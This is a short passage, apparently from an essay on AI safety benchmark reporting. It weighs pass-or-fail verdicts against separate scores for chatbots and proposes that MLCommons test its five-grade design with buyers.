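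A single pass-or-fail verdict for each company should be harder to turn into a ranking than a long list of verdicts, because there is nothing to add up. But, as in government purchasing, a company that already passes gains nothing from improving. Separate scores are also more promising when it makes no sense to add them, as with scores for knowledge of biology and resistance to attack. Limits on advertising could plausibly help too, but the only way to tell would be to see how companies and reporters used the grades.

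MLCommons could test its design fairly cheaply by showing some buyers the five grades and others the exact failure rates for the same chatbots, then asking each group which chatbot they would choose and how much more they would pay for it.
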